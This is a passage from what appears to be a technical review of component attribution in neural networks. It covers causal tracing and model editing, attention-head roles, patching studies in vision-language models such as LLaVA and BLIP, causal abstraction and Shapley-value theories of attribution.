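Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

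The second figure makes the failure look somewhat worse than it was. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance is probably the gap between the last layer and the others, which left tracing little to explain. But tracing also added little when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing procedures and with different aims, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It did best when the editing task was most like tracing, in that the model had to give the right answer despite a noisy subject.

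Several replies are possible, and they lead to different conclusions about the original claim.

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing measures which vectors carry information about the answer in an ordinary run, while editing depends on where a new vector can override that information. These places can differ because the stream is a sum. Suppose five blocks each add 1 to the logit for "Seattle". An edit that adds 8 to the logit for "Paris" will change the answer whether it is made in one of those five blocks or in a sixth that contributed nothing. On this view, tracing can still be valid, but a successful edit is no evidence of where the fact was stored.

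Hase and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with this explanation. Later layers depend on particular inputs, and swapping layers can badly damage a model, so the place where information enters should matter. Meng and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the opposite about layer order, and they had conjectured that any middle block could store any fact equally well. If they are right, edits should succeed across the middle layers, but the match between tracing and the best editing layer would be much weaker confirmation.

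Another reply is that the two studies compared different quantities. Meng and colleagues averaged over facts before comparing layers, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Middle layers may be the best place to edit on average even if the layer with the strongest tracing effect for a particular fact doesn't help predict the best layer for editing that fact.

Even the averaged version of the claim depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested it in two models that fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of generating text from left to right. The rank correlation across layers between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because editing in Dream kept working beyond the layers with the largest tracing effects.

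Tracing may also be too sensitive to wording to identify one layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16 with one phrasing, 12 with another and 20 with a third. For the Space Needle, the layer changed from 18 to 14. If wording can shift the result that much, tracing could not predict the best layer for a fact even if one existed. These few examples don't establish an error rate, but an easy test would be to trace every fact under several phrasings and average the results before comparing them with edits.

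The last reply is that the edits targeted the wrong components. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look a fact up from components that later extract it for the answer. When edits could change only about 6 million weights, those guided by causal tracing or attribution patching changed a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. Better localisation might therefore still help editing. However, the comparison depends on the paper's own list of lookup components, so it cannot show whether that list is correct.

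More than one kind of score supports the general claim that feed-forward blocks help to recall facts. In the two diffusion models, a gradient-based score and direct removal of feed-forward blocks both ranked the layers almost the same way as tracing did, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. All three methods used windows of ten layers, which smooths the curves and tends to raise such correlations. The stronger claim, that a given fact is stored in a few neurons or one layer, has no comparable support.

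### Heads that learn from the prompt

A language model can pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, attributed much of this ability to induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. In "Dr Okafor arrived, and everyone stood up for Dr", an earlier head records at "Okafor" that "Dr" came just before it. At the second "Dr", the induction head attends to "Okafor" because of this record and raises the logit for "Okafor".

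Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure improved abruptly early in training, in the same period that induction heads formed. In small models without feed-forward blocks, they showed by intervention that the heads were responsible, but for larger models their evidence was mostly correlational.

Copying cannot explain how a model continues "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:" with "slow", a word that does not appear in the prompt. Function-vector heads may explain how models do this kind of task. To find them, researchers record a head's average output on prompts with correct examples, then patch it into the model's run on prompts whose example answers have been shuffled. A head scores highly if the patch makes the right answer more probable, which suggests that its output encodes the task itself.

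Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads by removing each kind from 12 language models. Accuracy on tasks presented through a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Induction heads play a larger role in the older measure, which is how much a model's predictions improve later in a text. This is understandable, since copying the names and phrases that recur in ordinary text helps prediction, while a task presented through examples usually requires the model to work out a rule.

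The first test favours function-vector heads because of the scores used to select the heads. Researchers select function-vector heads by their effect on answers to example-based tasks, which is close to what the test measures, but select induction heads by their attention to repeated sequences. The comparison still corrects the earlier claim, because removing a head that drives learning from examples should affect performance.

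Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training. They speculate that induction helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Removing heads from a trained model cannot test this, just as it could not show whether spare translation heads had been useful during training.

Evidence for both kinds of head comes from more than one method. Researchers first identified their roles from attention patterns or patching, and interventions later supported those roles. Which kind drives in-context learning depends on how one measures their contributions.

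### Recognisable functions

Voita and colleagues described three roles for attention heads in 2019. Positional heads put their largest attention weight on a fixed neighbour, such as the previous word, at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads attended to words in a particular grammatical relation. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

Grammatical relations often link words at a typical distance, so each syntactic head was compared with a rule that always picks the most common distance. In the English–Russian news model, the best head found a verb's object 78% of the time, and the rule found it 41% of the time. For adjectives and the nouns they describe, the best head scored 74% in one direction and the rule 72%, so a head could seem to track this relation merely by attending to a neighbouring word.

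These heads were important by two measures. They ranked highly by relevance propagation, and their gates tended to close last during pruning. With 17 of the 48 encoder heads left, at least one head still played each role.

In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025), Kahardipraja and colleagues used relevance scores to sort attention heads by where the information for an answer comes from. In-context heads interpret the instructions or retrieve information from a supplied passage, while parametric heads supply what the model learned about entities in training. They then changed the heads' attention weights, and inserted vectors extracted from the heads, to check that both kinds could influence the answer. Using relevance scores and interventions together gives stronger evidence than using either alone.

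This division also complicates the claim about feed-forward blocks. If some attention heads hold knowledge about entities, then feed-forward blocks are not the only components that store facts.

Elhelo and Geva, in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2025), dispense with prompts altogether. For each head they compute

M = E × W_V × W_O × U

where E holds the input embeddings, U is the matrix that produces the logits, and W_V and W_O are the head's own value and output matrices. Each row of M shows which tokens the head would promote if it attended to a given token. To score a head for an operation such as country to capital, they take known pairs and count how often the right target is among the highest entries in the row. If "Paris" is near the top of the row for "France", and the same holds for 60 of 100 countries, the head scores 0.6.

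The score needs no sample of prompts and no corrupted input, so it avoids most of the settings that make other scores hard to compare. But it leaves out the queries and keys, so it cannot show when a head attends to a country. It also relies on the vector at "France" still resembling the word's embedding when the head reads it, which becomes less likely after several layers. Elhelo and Geva report that, for 20 operations in six models, the scores correlate with what the heads write in ordinary runs, and that intervening on the heads changes the model's predictions. For some operations, they also found heads that earlier studies had missed.

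A head that performs an operation in this sense may also do other things. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites Nam and colleagues' learned gates as evidence that a head's effect depends on its context and on the other heads.

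## What component scores have shown in vision-language models

In language models, researchers can corrupt a prompt about a fact by altering the few tokens that name its subject. Images are harder to corrupt because they take up many more tokens. LLaVA, an openly released model that joins a vision encoder to a language model, turns each picture into 576 tokens, and a multimodal version of Microsoft's Phi-2 uses 729. There is also no obvious neutral picture, since the model may respond even to a grey rectangle as an image.

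Another problem is that a model can often answer without using the picture. Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues (2021), in *VisQA*, built a tool for inspecting and switching off attention heads to find such cases. Their example is a model that has learned to answer "yellow" whenever someone asks about the colour of a banana. If it gives "yellow" a probability of 0.80 without the picture and 0.90 with it, removing the picture lowers that probability by only 0.10. The components that process the picture therefore get low scores, even if they would matter a great deal for a green banana. The recovery formula divides by this 0.10, so a chance fluctuation of 0.02 becomes a recovery of 0.2.

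### Ways to corrupt an image

The choice of corruption limits what a patching result can show.

| Corruption | What restoring a component can show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the image vectors | The component carries something that the noise destroyed | One component may recover very little when hundreds of vectors are noisy |
| A grey image, or one average vector at every image position | The component carries something that depends on the picture's content | Training contained few such inputs, or none |
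| Removed regions | The component carries information about the object there | Overlapping regions may still show the object |
| Another image at random | The component carries something that differs between the two images | The images differ in many ways, and may share the property of interest |
| A matched image that differs in one respect | The component carries that property | Suitable pairs are scarce, and backgrounds often differ too |
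| Changed words in the question, same image | The component carries what those words contribute | The image is the same in both runs |

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues applied three of these corruptions to the same parts of one model. They first trained sparse autoencoders on Google's PaliGemma 2 and selected features for spatial relations, unsafe content and text within images. They then kept the question fixed, replaced the picture, and measured how much each feature's average activation changed.

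| Features | Another image | Grey image | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | −7.2% | −8.3% | −13.2% |
| Unsafe content | −4.2% | −21.8% | −8.6% |
| Text within images | −16.6% | −36.8% | −28.7% |

Replacing the picture with a grey image affects features for unsafe content much more than spatial features, but replacing it with random pixels or another image affects spatial features more. Batra and colleagues write that the grey image was the most disruptive throughout, but random pixels had a larger effect on spatial features. They attribute the small drops in the first column to the replacement images, which come from the same dataset and often contain the property too. Most photographs show something beside something else, so substituting a random one is a weak test of a feature for "beside".

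### Early studies of attention and missing inputs

The first vision-language Transformers extended BERT. An object detector proposed regions of the picture, typically 36, and the model processed these alongside the words of a caption. UNITER used a single stack of layers for both, while LXMERT processed words and regions separately before exchanging information between them.

*Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020) studied both models, mostly through their attention weights. In UNITER, the summary token, whose final vector is used for the model's predictions, put more total attention on words than on image regions, especially in the middle layers. Cao and colleagues concluded that the model relies more on text. They also looked for heads in which at least one region put more than half its attention on the words. One head did this on 92% of the image–caption pairs, but only 15%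 of the 144 heads did it on more than half of the pairs.

The debate over text models had already established that attention weights do not show whether a model uses what it attends to. Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, therefore removed inputs and measured how much worse the predictions became. They tested five models, including UNITER and LXMERT, on 1,000 pictures with five captions each. In one test, the model had to fill in a masked phrase, such as "girl", after they replaced either the matching image regions or all regions with the average region vector. In the other, it had to identify a masked region after they masked either the matching phrase or the whole caption.

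Removing the whole picture made word prediction up to 25% worse, but removing the whole caption made image region prediction only 1% to 10% worse. Removing just the matching phrase made region prediction 0.5% to 3% worse. The models predicted words better than a text-only BERT trained on similar captions when they had the picture, but worse when they didn't. Frank and colleagues concluded that these models use vision to predict language much more than they use language to predict vision.

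Removing only the matching object had a fairly small effect compared with removing the whole picture, partly because neighbouring regions overlap the object. When Frank and colleagues removed more of these overlapping regions, the effect grew.

The two studies seem to disagree about the direction of influence between image and text. Cao and colleagues found that image regions attended to their matching phrases more than phrases attended to their matching regions, and took this as indirect evidence that the text side receives little visual information. Frank and colleagues found that word predictions depend heavily on the image.

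Comparing Cao and colleagues' weights with their own random controls removes much of the conflict. Averaged over the seven categories they list for UNITER, the best head's attention from a region to its phrase is 0.19, compared with 0.105 to a random phrase. Attention from a phrase to its region is 0.06, compared with 0.038 to a random region. Matching therefore raises attention by a factor of about 1.8 in the first direction and 1.7 in the second. The raw weights differ mostly because regions attend more to any phrase than phrases do to any region.

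The finding that text dominates the summary token is compatible with the ablation result, because the vectors at the word positions can already contain visual information by the time the summary token attends to them.

Frank and colleagues suspect that the models ignore captions when predicting regions because of their training data. The region labels came from the object detector, whose top label matched the human one only 38% of the time, so captions were a poor guide to what the models had to predict. The models still made almost no use of the text when tested on human labels. This is consistent with the explanation, since they had already been trained on the detector's labels, but a proper test would require retraining them on clean labels.

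### What single heads add in CLIP

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has one encoder for images and another for text, and training gives an image and its caption similar vectors. In the versions whose image encoder is a Transformer, part of the image vector is a sum of contributions from attention heads. Its similarity to a caption therefore splits into one term per head, apart from scaling:

contribution of head h = (what h adds to the image vector) · (caption vector)

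CLIP embeds images and text in a shared space, so a head's contribution to the image representation can be scored against a caption, just as direct logit attribution scores a component's output against a vocabulary token. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used this shared space to label heads. For each of 64 heads in the late layers, they collected the head's contributions over many images and searched for a set of text descriptions that explained most of the variation. Some heads had specific roles, which they then used to retrieve images by a particular property and to make the model rely less on spurious correlations.

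The labels describe what varies between images, so a head that adds the same vector to every image gets no useful label, however large that vector is. The scores also leave out indirect effects, as other direct logit attribution scores do.

Single heads may also be too coarse a unit. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) studies versions of CLIP whose encoder is a convolutional network with a single attention layer at the end. These models have few heads relative to the number of concepts, so each head encodes several concepts. The paper divides each head's contribution among the neurons that feed it and finds that the model keeps much of its accuracy when everything except a small set of neuron–head pairs is replaced with mean values.

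*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) ablated the 144 heads of a smaller CLIP model one at a time and tested how well the model matched images with captions. Some ablations improved mean recall, by up to 1.2%, though that figure is probably too high because it is the best of 144 results. Ablating all the individually harmful heads together improved matching further on several test subsets, which is stronger evidence that some heads hurt this task. Those heads may still help with other tasks.

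### Noise and matched images in BLIP

BLIP is an older model whose text layers receive image information through cross-attention, with queries from the words and keys and values from the image. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to BLIP in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*. They added noise to the image embeddings and restored parts of the model while it answered questions. Later layers mattered most at every token.

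Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, suspected that the noise had caused this result. They built pairs of images that differ in one labelled respect, such as a puppy and a goat lying on grass, or a happy face and an angry one. The model chose between two named answers, as in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" They ran the model on the second image, restored one module's output from the run on the first, and measured how far the probability or logit difference shifted toward the first image's answer.

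The earlier study concentrated on feed-forward blocks in BLIP's decoder, while Golovanevsky and colleagues examined the encoder layers in which text attends to the image, so the two results are not comparable on their own. But Golovanevsky and colleagues also ran the noise method on the modules they had studied. It again highlighted only the last feed-forward block, while matched images highlighted earlier and middle ones. Since the modules were the same, the type of corruption must account for this difference.

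They argue that noise is unreliable partly because many studies of other Transformers have found the middle layers to be important. That argument judges the method by whether it gives the expected answer. A better check used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make new matched images by repainting one part of a picture. These images gave a very similar pattern, so the pattern does not depend on one collection of photographs. One plausible reason for the noise result is that heavy noise damages too much for any middle block to repair. Restoring the last block can still help because little comes after it.

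Golovanevsky and colleagues also corrupted the text by replacing both answer options with two wrong ones. This highlighted early and middle feed-forward blocks, while changing the image highlighted the middle ones. The same difference appeared in LLaVA.

In each model, they found some attention heads that had large patching effects on every task. In BLIP, some of these heads detected the relevant object and others suppressed it. In LLaVA, these heads only carried out what they call outlier suppression, and none grounded the answer in a particular part of the image. They attribute the difference to the models' designs, since LLaVA has no separate cross-attention and mixes image and text tokens in ordinary self-attention.

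### Where LLaVA recalls facts about a picture

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, asked whether a model recalls facts about a pictured object in the same place as facts about a named one. They first added noise to all 576 image tokens and to the phrase that refers to the picture, but restoring parts of the model then recovered too little to be informative. They therefore kept the picture unchanged and corrupted only the phrase. For a picture of the Space Needle, the clean question was "Which city is this building located in?" and the corrupted question asked about the Taj Mahal. They then restored activations layer by layer and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" rose.

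In LLaVA, restoring single feed-forward blocks in layers 1 to 4 had large effects. When LLaVA's underlying language model was given the same facts as text, the effective blocks were in layers 4 to 7, and only restoring about five layers at once had a clear effect. Basu and colleagues concluded that LLaVA stores the relevant information in earlier layers and uses less of its memory to retrieve it.

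The experiment's design allows a simpler explanation of the early peak. In LLaVA the picture comes before the question, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The image positions therefore hold identical vectors in both runs, and patching them can have no effect. The runs differ only in the phrase. Restoring an early block at "this building" may mainly restore the information that the question is about the picture, after which later layers can look up the city as usual. If so, the early peak shows where the model processes the phrase, and the fact could be stored elsewhere.

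Two other results fit this reading. When Basu and colleagues used questions that also contained a text condition, such as a year, the information for that condition came from a broader range of early and middle layers. Golovanevsky and colleagues found an earlier peak when they changed the text than when they changed the image, but their tasks involved recognising what a picture shows rather than recalling facts about it, so the comparison is loose. A direct test would keep "this building" in both runs and swap the picture of the Space Needle for one of the Taj Mahal.

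Basu and colleagues traced how information moves by computing attention contributions, which multiply each attention weight by the vector that the head transfers. In the first attention layer, the phrase received most from about the last 36 image tokens. They suggest that these tokens may summarise the picture. But if the tokens form a 24 by 24 grid read row by row, the last 36 cover only the bottom row and a half, which will seldom contain the most informative part of the picture. They are also the image tokens closest to the question, so position alone might explain the pattern. Removing these tokens would show whether the answer depends on them.

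Attention in layers 16 and 17 then carried information from the phrase to the end of the question. This step resembles the one found in language models, where middle attention layers move a recalled fact to the final position. The size of these contributions somewhat predicted whether the answer would be right. The contribution was larger for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 63% of the time, while the model's confidence was higher for the correct answer 76% of the time.

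### Module contributions and editing

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing*, came to what looks like the opposite conclusion about LLaVA. They found that deep layers contribute most to an answer. For each attention or feed-forward output at the last position, they projected the vector onto the vocabulary and computed

contribution = √(P × L)

where P is the probability of the answer token if one applies softmax to this module's logits alone, and L is the module's logit for that token, divided by the largest absolute value over all modules.

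This combination exaggerates differences between modules. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, one module gives the answer a logit of 2 and another gives it 8, and both give every other token 0. P is 0.00023 for the first module and 0.085 for the second. With 8 as the largest value, L is 0.25 for the first and 1 for the second. The contributions are 0.0076 and 0.29, a ratio of 38, although the second module adds only four times as much to the logit. If a module lowers the answer's logit, the number under the root is negative, so the module's contribution is not a real number.

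In a second step, Chen and colleagues added noise to one image vector at a time and measured how much this changed the direction of the next attention output at the last token. In deep layers, the most influential vectors covered the objects mentioned in the question. They infer that shallow layers gather the question's content at the last token and deep layers then extract the answer from the relevant part of the image.

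The two studies mostly do not conflict over early and deep layers, because they measured different effects at different positions. Basu and colleagues restored activations at the phrase and let the later computation change in response, so an early block's score could include its effects through later components. The other study's module contributions measure only each module's direct effect on the answer at the last position.

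Both groups also used their findings to edit the model.

| | MultEdit (Basu and colleagues) | VisEdit (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Weights of an early feed-forward block | Image vectors, through a trained adapter |
| Where | One of the early layers that tracing identified | Before the deep layers with high contributions |
| How the edit finds its target | The vector at the end of the phrase that refers to the picture | A module that picks out regions relevant to the question |

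On about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, MultEdit raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82, and to 0.76 when the question was reworded. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. For facts about rare landmarks, the probability after editing was 0.83, or 0.79 when the question was reworded. Editing early layers worked better than editing middle or late ones. However, the unrelated questions came from other parts of the dataset, so this test gives little evidence of what happens when someone asks the edited question about a different building.

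VisEdit outperformed editors adapted from language models on LLaVA and two other models. Two methods have therefore succeeded by editing opposite ends of the network, each guided by its own scores. This fits Hase and colleagues' argument that a successful edit is weak evidence of where the answer originally came from in the model.

### Heads that attend to the relevant region

Attention maps make it easy to find heads that attend to the right part of an image, but attention sinks complicate the search. *See What You Are Told* (Kang et al., 2025) reports that some image tokens attract high attention whatever the question. Like sinks in language models, these tokens have unusually large values in certain dimensions. Removing them hardly affected the models' performance, so much of the attention to an image may not affect the answer. Moving attention from these tokens to other image tokens improved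 performance.

A companion paper, *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads For Visual Grounding* (2025), searched for heads whose attention reliably marks the object that a phrase describes. Three of these localisation heads were enough to find objects about as well as models trained for that purpose. This shows that the heads' attention maps contain the object's location, but testing whether the model needs those heads to answer a question requires an intervention.

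*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) used a task with pictures containing letters, in which the model has to follow a pointer in the prompt to the right one. The paper patched the queries of one head at a time from one example into another and selected the 32 heads with the strongest effects. It then compared them with the top 100 heads from other researchers' earlier list, which was based on observing attention.

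| Intervention | 32 heads found by patching | 100 heads found by attention |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the queries, so that the model reads the letter at the other example's location | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Let the heads read the other picture's values, so that the model gives that picture's letter | 93.7% | 50.0% |

Random heads from the same layers as the 32 never redirected the model when patched in the same way. Selecting heads by attention therefore did find many that matter, but it took three times as many heads to produce a smaller effect. Part of this gap is expected in the first row, because the paper selected its heads using that kind of intervention. The second row is a more independent test, and the gap there is larger.

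Two further results show that these 32 heads are usually sufficient for a right answer but usually not necessary. When only these heads could attend to the image at the point where the model looks up the letter, the model answered correctly 95.1% of the time, compared with 4.8% for random heads. Blocking these 32 heads from attending to the image still left the model right 88.2% of the time. Other heads must provide an alternative route, like the backup name movers in GPT-2-small.

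These heads do not necessarily contradict the finding that LLaVA's consistently important heads do not ground answers in the image. Golovanevsky and colleagues looked for heads with large effects across all their tasks, and asked the model to name a property of a picture. A head that looks up a location may matter on only one task and so be excluded. The studies also used different models.

Batra and colleagues recently used attribution patching to find which heads drive their spatial features. They measured the strength of a feature at the text positions after the image, rather than the probability of an answer. In the corrupted run, they gave every image position the same average vector, computed from 256 other examples. They estimated each head's effect twice, once with the gradient on the clean run and once with the gradient on the corrupted run, and took absolute values before averaging.

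The two versions mostly agreed on the strongest heads. For features representing "in front of" and "at the back of" in LLaVA-MORE, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B, they shared two of their top three heads, and these were the same two layer 13 heads for both features. For "above", a feature in layer 7, they shared only one. The top heads attended to relevant regions and the lowest-ranked heads did not. This makes the ranking more plausible, but exact patching of the top heads would be stronger evidence. The average vector preserves only the mean of the image tokens, although Batra and colleagues describe it as preserving their statistics. A picture whose tokens are all identical has no spatial layout, so the estimate mixes the effect of removing a particular arrangement with the effect of using an input unlike any real image.

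### The same task in text and in images

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin et al., 2025) compared the circuits that several vision-language models use for text and image versions of the same task, such as counting words in a list or objects in a picture. The models generally did better on the text version. The two circuits had few components in common, but their functions were more similar than this suggests. The main differences were in how the models processed the list or picture itself.

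Low overlap alone would be weak evidence of separate mechanisms, since circuits for a single task can also share few connections when researchers change the data or settings. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two circuits found for the same task in the same format. The evidence about function is stronger because it comes from interventions. Nikankin and colleagues found that image vectors come to resemble the matching text vectors only in late layers, when little computation remains to use them. Patching these late-layer image vectors back into earlier layers closed about a third of the accuracy gap between images and text on average.

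## What causal, game-theoretic and approximation theories supply

Xi and colleagues complained that attribution work often lacks a unified theoretical basis. Several theories of attribution exist, but each defines only part of what a component score means, and researchers must decide the rest.

| Theory | What it defines | Methods it covers | What the researcher still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation | The effect of a component's output for one pair of inputs | Activation patching, path patching | The inputs, the output measure, the components |
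| Causal abstraction | When a network carries out a simpler algorithm | Swaps that test a proposed algorithm | The algorithm, how it maps onto the network, which swaps to test |
| Shapley's axioms | How to divide an output among components | Shapley value sampling | What an absent component writes, the list of components |
| Local function approximation | A score as a coefficient in a simple model fitted to the network | Eight methods for input features, and perhaps component methods | The region to fit, the measure of error, the form of the simple model |

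### When a network carries out an algorithm

Causal inference treats a system as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In a Transformer, the variables are activations and the layers supply the rules. An intervention overrides one rule and sets its variable to a chosen value. Interventions are all that mediation analysis needs to compute a component's exact effect for one pair of prompts. But the effect measures only how much the component changes the output, so it cannot show that a head copies the recipient's name, which is a claim about the algorithm the network follows.

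Causal abstraction addresses claims of that kind. Geiger and colleagues developed it for neural networks, building on definitions that Beckers and Halpern published in 2019. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm with a few inner variables, then checks whether changing part of the network has the same result as changing the matching variable in the algorithm.

One standard task gives the network four items and asks whether two comparisons agree. Suppose the proposed algorithm first computes L (whether the first two items match) and R (whether the last two match), then answers "true" if L and R are the same.

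| Input | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABC | true | false | false |
| ABCC | false | true | false |
| AABC, with L taken from ABCC | false | false | true |

If some part of the network stores L, copying that part's activations from the ABCC run into the AABC run should change the network's answer to "true". Copying activations in this way is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

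Activation patching makes the same kind of swap, usually with a whole head or block, but without predicting the result. A head can have a large patching effect and still fail this test if it changes the output in ways the algorithm doesn't predict.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not reveal where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own non-overlapping block of the network. Because networks may spread one variable over many neurons, Geiger and colleagues first apply a reversible function, the alignment map, to a layer's activations, then swap values in the new coordinates and map the result back. Their search method uses gradient descent to find the map and considers only rotations.

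The definition itself does not require such a simple map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The main conditions, which the researchers consider reasonable, are that each layer's activations still distinguish all possible inputs and that, for every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it.

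Roughly, the proof works because the activations identify the input, so the map itself can compute L and R and write them into separate coordinates, even if the network never compares the items. After a swap, the inverse map can return a state that produces the answer the algorithm would give.

Maps that researchers can train in practice come close to this. In a small network with random weights, the most complex map reached an accuracy above 80% on the comparison task. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on prompts of the Mary and John type. Their proposed algorithm had one inner variable, the order in which the names recur. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, even though those models cannot do the task.

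This is possible because applying a reversible map to the activations and then inverting it leaves them unchanged unless something is swapped in between. The model's ordinary answers therefore stay wrong even though its answers after swaps are right.

Sutter and colleagues describe the theorem as a form of extreme overfitting, and one of their experiments suggests checking for it by testing the learned map on prompts with names not used in training. Accuracy was low on these prompts, although held-out prompts with familiar names had not exposed the problem. Another algorithm, which copies the first item before computing the answer, stayed near 50% under every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, so even complex maps do not fit everything in practice.

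Restricting the map to linear functions helps. An eight-layer non-linear map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, even before the 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map approached that accuracy only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify favouring linear maps because of it.

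The restriction is reasonable if models store variables linearly, and the evidence on that is mixed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, but it cites small recurrent networks with such representations. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead by linking causally unrelated features that together imitate the proposed variable. In one test, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations failed on tasks that needed a more expressive map, but more flexible linear maps made spurious results more likely.

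Most component scores avoid this objection because they swap whole heads or blocks and use no learned map. In Sutter and colleagues' comparison task, leaving the activations unmapped generally gave the lowest accuracy, so it leaves the least room for a spurious fit. But whole-component swaps can miss a variable that the network spreads over parts of several components. Learned masks fall between whole-component swaps and learned maps, since they optimise which components to swap.

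### What Shapley's axioms fix

A second theory starts from the problem of dividing credit. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how to split the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. With v(S) as before, the output measure when only the components in S keep their normal outputs, his four axioms are:

1. Efficiency: the scores sum to v(all components) − v(none).
2. Symmetry: two components that add the same amount to every set of the others get the same score.
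3. Null component: a component that adds nothing to any set scores 0.
4. Additivity: if the output measure is the sum of two measures, each component's score is the sum of its scores on the two.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. The one-number model shows how they determine the result. Its output is 0 with both parts replaced by zero, 2 with only the head, 0 with only the block, and 3 with both. This is the sum of two simpler measures, one equal to 2 whenever the head is present and the other equal to 1 only when both are present. In the first, the block adds nothing, so the head gets all 2. In the second, the head and block are interchangeable, so each gets ½. Adding these shares gives the head 2.5 and the block 0.5, the same as averaging over orders.

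Single-component deletion satisfies the last three axioms and fails only efficiency, which is why its scores summed to 4 in this model when the output was 3. This failure doesn't matter to someone who wants to know the effect of pruning one head.

The axioms do not specify v, which depends on the values used to replace absent components. In the earlier model with output min(3, A + B) + C, where A and B each write 3 and C writes 1, replacing absent components with zero gives A, B and C Shapley values of 1.5, 1.5 and 1. Suppose instead that each absent component is replaced with its average over many prompts, and that these averages are 2, 2 and 0. Then A + B is always at least 4, so the cap always applies and A and B score 0, while C still scores 1. C now ranks above A and B instead of below them, yet both sets of scores satisfy all four axioms.

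Shapley values also depend on how the researcher chooses to divide the model into components. If the output is 1 when three heads are all present and 0 otherwise, each head gets ⅓. If the researcher scores two of them together as one component, the third head's score rises to ½. Shapley values for heads and for whole layers can therefore disagree even when both are exact.

Other rules drop one of the axioms, as the Banzhaf value does with efficiency. It averages a component's contribution over all sets of the other components, weighting each set equally. In the three-head example it gives each head ¼, since both other heads are present in one of the four sets. A regression estimates Banzhaf values when each component is ablated independently with probability ½. COAR would therefore estimate them at that ablation rate, and its scores need not sum to the output.

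### Scores as local approximations

A third theory treats attribution as curve fitting. Zhang and colleagues report that Han and colleagues (2022) used it to unify eight methods for scoring input features, including gradients, integrated gradients and a form of SHAP, a widely used approximation to Shapley values. Each method fits a simple model to the network near a chosen input, and the methods differ only in the neighbourhood they fit and the loss they use to measure error.

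In the earlier levelling-off example, a line fitted to tiny changes around the component's value of 8 has a slope of 0, while a line through the outputs at 0 and 8 has a slope of ⅛. Each line exactly fits the values it was fitted to. Two methods that disagree may therefore both describe the network correctly, but over different ranges. The theory makes those ranges explicit but doesn't determine which one a researcher should care about.

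Zhang and colleagues place methods for input features, training data and components in one table. The following is a shortened version.

| Technique | Input features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one thing at a time | Cover part of an image | Retrain without one example | Activation patching |
| Shapley value | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Other game-theoretic values | Several | Data Banzhaf | None listed |
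| First-order gradients | Gradient × input | Compare training and test gradients | Attribution patching |
| Second-order gradients | Integrated Hessians | Influence functions | None listed |
| Linear fit | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The empty cells suggest new methods. For example, a second-order method for components could measure how strongly two heads interact, which a single gradient does not measure.

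However, the table groups methods only by technique, and Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that Han and colleagues' result extends to components. If it does, component methods would approximate the model's predictions as a function of its components.

The idea works for some methods. The name mover's scores from deletion (0.8) and from the two regressions (0.92 and 1.4) are all slopes of linear fits to the same function. The fits differ in how often the backup is present in the states they cover. The idea also works for attribution patching, which uses the slope at a single point.

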